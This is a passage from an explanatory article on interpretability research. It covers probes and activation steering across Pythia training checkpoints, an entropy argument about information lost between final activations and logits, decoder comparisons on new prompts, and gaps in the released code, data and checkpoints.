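Steering could repair more errors late in training because the probe picks the right word more often, or because the model responds more strongly to a push. To compare these explanations, Ravulapalli and Chadha also steered toward the correct word, which the experimenter knows. The table gives the number of errors repaired:

| Model | Step | Errors | Correct word as target | Probe's word as target | Random direction |
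|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

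The 64% here is slightly below the 0.668 reported above because the two figures come from different versions of the steering. In the table, the directions come from the probe's weights.

At step 8,000, pushing Pythia-1.4B toward the correct word already worked well. Pushing it toward the word the probe predicted repaired far fewer errors, so the main obstacle at that point was the probe's inaccurate predictions.

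Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that totals like these can't separate the two explanations, but they do set limits. When the probe picks the correct word, the two pushes are identical and have the same result. The whole difference between the two columns must therefore come from errors where the probe picked a wrong word:

share repaired with correct word − share repaired with probe's word = share with a wrong target × difference in repair rate on those errors

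At step 8,000 the correct word repaired 183 more errors than the probe's word did. Each error can add at most one to that difference, and only if the probe was wrong on it, so the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298 errors and right on at most 39%.

At the last checkpoint, pushing the model toward the probe's word repaired 64% of errors. A push toward a wrong word can repair an error by accident, because it also weakens the word the model had chosen. If such pushes repaired errors as often as pushes in random directions did, the probe must have been right on at least 61% of errors. If the probe had not improved since step 8,000, pushes toward wrong words would have had to repair more than 40% of the errors they were used on, which seems unlikely. So in Pythia-1.4B, a better probe explains much of the growth in repair after step 8,000. Over the same period, the repair rate for pushes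 toward the correct word grew only from 80% to 89%.

A separate set of prompts supports this. The probe was right on 23% of Pythia-1.4B's errors at step 8,000 and on 83% at the end. However, the steering counts imply a figure of at most 75% at the end, so the probes or prompts in the two experiments can't have been equivalent.

The same reasoning is inconclusive for Pythia-6.9B. The probe was right on at most 71% of errors at step 8,000 and at least about half at the end, so it may or may not have improved. The repair rate with the correct word nearly doubled over the same period, so something besides the choice of target also changed.

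That other change could be in the probe rather than in how the model responds. Even when the experimenter supplies the correct word, the direction toward that word comes from the probe's weights. If the probe is poor, steering may fail even though the model would have responded to a better direction. This could explain the 3% at step 1,000 in Pythia-1.4B. The researchers also steered at different layers at different checkpoints. Replacing the whole activation, at the same layer for every checkpoint, with one from a prompt where the model correctly answered "measure" would test the model's response without relying on a probe.

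Late in training, at least, the errors don't seem to come from the later layers being unable to respond to the encoding. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how sensitive the output was to small changes along the binding direction and found it no less sensitive on wrong answers than on right ones.

### The final state, the logits and the answer

When a probe finds the right word on an error, it's tempting to conclude that the model had the information and lost it before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why this doesn't follow. Let Z be the correct word, R the final activation at the last token, S the list of logits for the candidate words, and Ẑ the word with the highest logit. The model computes S from R alone, and Ẑ from S alone. A computation can't add information about Z that its input lacked, so

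H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Here H(Z | X) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Z that remains once we know X. The information lost between the final activation and the logits is H(Z | S) − H(Z | R). Comparing a probe with the model's answer covers both this step and the step from logits to answer. The second step alone can lose a lot of information, because it reduces a list of numbers to a single word.

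Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, Z = 0 and Z = 1. The final activation is R = Z, and the two logits are

S = (0, Z − 2)

The logits are (0, −2) when Z = 0 and (0, −1) when Z = 1. The first logit is higher both times, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z = 1. A probe on R is right on all of those errors, but so is a decoder that receives only the logits, because the second logit determines Z exactly. The uncertainty about Z is zero given either R or S and one bit given the answer, so no information about Z is lost between the activation and the logits.

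In this example, changing Z from 0 to 1 raises the second logit by 1 but never changes the answer, so the model uses Z for one output and not for the other. Adding a constant 1.5 to the second logit would make every answer correct, but a developer who saw only the probe's success might try to repair the readout instead.

Real models' logits also contain information that their answers don't reveal. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an image contained, say, a blue sphere. The models answered in one word, but linear probes on their highest logits could recover the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned. Ravulapalli and Chadha found something similar in six models tracking a variable through a Python program. A probe recovered the correct value in many cases where a model answered wrongly,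 but it never did better than the models' own logits.

When a model made an error in the binding task, the correct word was usually not a close second. At the end of pretraining, it ranked second on 43 of Pythia-1.4B's 193 errors in one set of prompts. The median gap between its logit and that of the top-ranked word was 1.629, which makes the top-ranked word about five times as likely. At step 1,000, the correct word ranked second on 12 of 232 errors, and the median gap made the top-ranked word about 19 times as likely. The full pattern of logits might still identify the correct word when it ranks low, as the losing logit does in the counterexample.

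### Comparing decoders on new prompts

To test whether the final activation holds more information than the logits, Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted one decoder to each. Both were linear classifiers for the 25 words, and the test prompts used different wording from the training prompts. They compared log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a decoder gives to the correct word. In the table, a negative difference favors the logits:

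| Pythia-1.4B step | Errors | Accuracy from final activation | Accuracy from logits | Difference in log loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 0.047 | 0.026 | −1.811 (−2.053 to −1.564) |
| 143,000 | 193 | 0.140 | 0.181 | −0.007 (−0.179 to 0.162) |

At the last checkpoint, the test found no advantage for the final activation. But neither decoder clearly beat 1/K (0.167), so neither was shown to find the correct pairing on these errors, and the comparison is a poor test of whether information disappears between the two stages. It also doesn't explain the earlier probes' high accuracies, because those probes read from other layers and used familiar wording. In Pythia-1.4B, even with familiar wording, the final layer's probe scored 0.317 lower than the best layer's probe. The inequality doesn't cover the step from a middle layer to the final one, because the layers in between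 can also take in information from other tokens.

The inequality holds for ideal decoders, so it is consistent with the early result, in which the decoder had a much lower loss with the logits than with the activation they come from. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted text, which contains the same information as the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Processing can therefore make information easier to use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves a similar result for decoders that learn from limited data.

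The decoder for the final activation had to fit weights for 2,048 numbers from only 20 examples per word, while the decoder for the logits had 25 numbers as input. At step 1,000, both were about as accurate as chance, so the activation decoder probably had the higher loss because it assigned high probabilities to wrong answers.

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers a more direct comparison by measuring what a representation adds to a baseline. One would fit one decoder to the logits alone and another to the logits and the final activation together. With enough training data, the second should do at least as well as the first because it can ignore the activation, and any improvement would estimate what the activation adds to the logits. The test would need many more examples per word, and decoders that clearly beat 1/K on examples the model gets wrong.

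### What other researchers can check

Ravulapalli and Chadha list many gaps in their records. The public code belongs to an earlier version of the analysis. The released package omits the data behind the reinforcement learning results, the error groups and the steering table, as well as the saved activations for the decoder comparison. They also lack the program that produced the OLMo 2 pretraining results, so nobody can check how those probes' layers were chosen. They excluded an older Pythia plot because its layers had been selected using test accuracy, which inflates the scores.

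A second implementation of the Pythia-1.4B experiment, which shared no analysis code with the first, also found that probe accuracy grew faster than the model's accuracy. But its numbers were much higher. The probe was right on 95% of the final model's errors, and the model reached an accuracy of 0.610. The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than its size. This version found no evidence that probe accuracy began to rise before the model's accuracy did, but the probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so an earlier rise could have been missed.

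The public checkpoints can be faulty too. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out Pythia-2.8B because some of its checkpoints had duplicate weights. Xun compared hashes (short fingerprints of each file's contents) and found identical weights under different step numbers in public copies of that model. A probe retrained on such copies would show a plateau even if the model had changed during those steps.

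The steering files contain only totals. If they also listed the probe's word and the result of each push for every prompt, readers could calculate how often the probe identified the right target and how often the model responded to the push in those cases.
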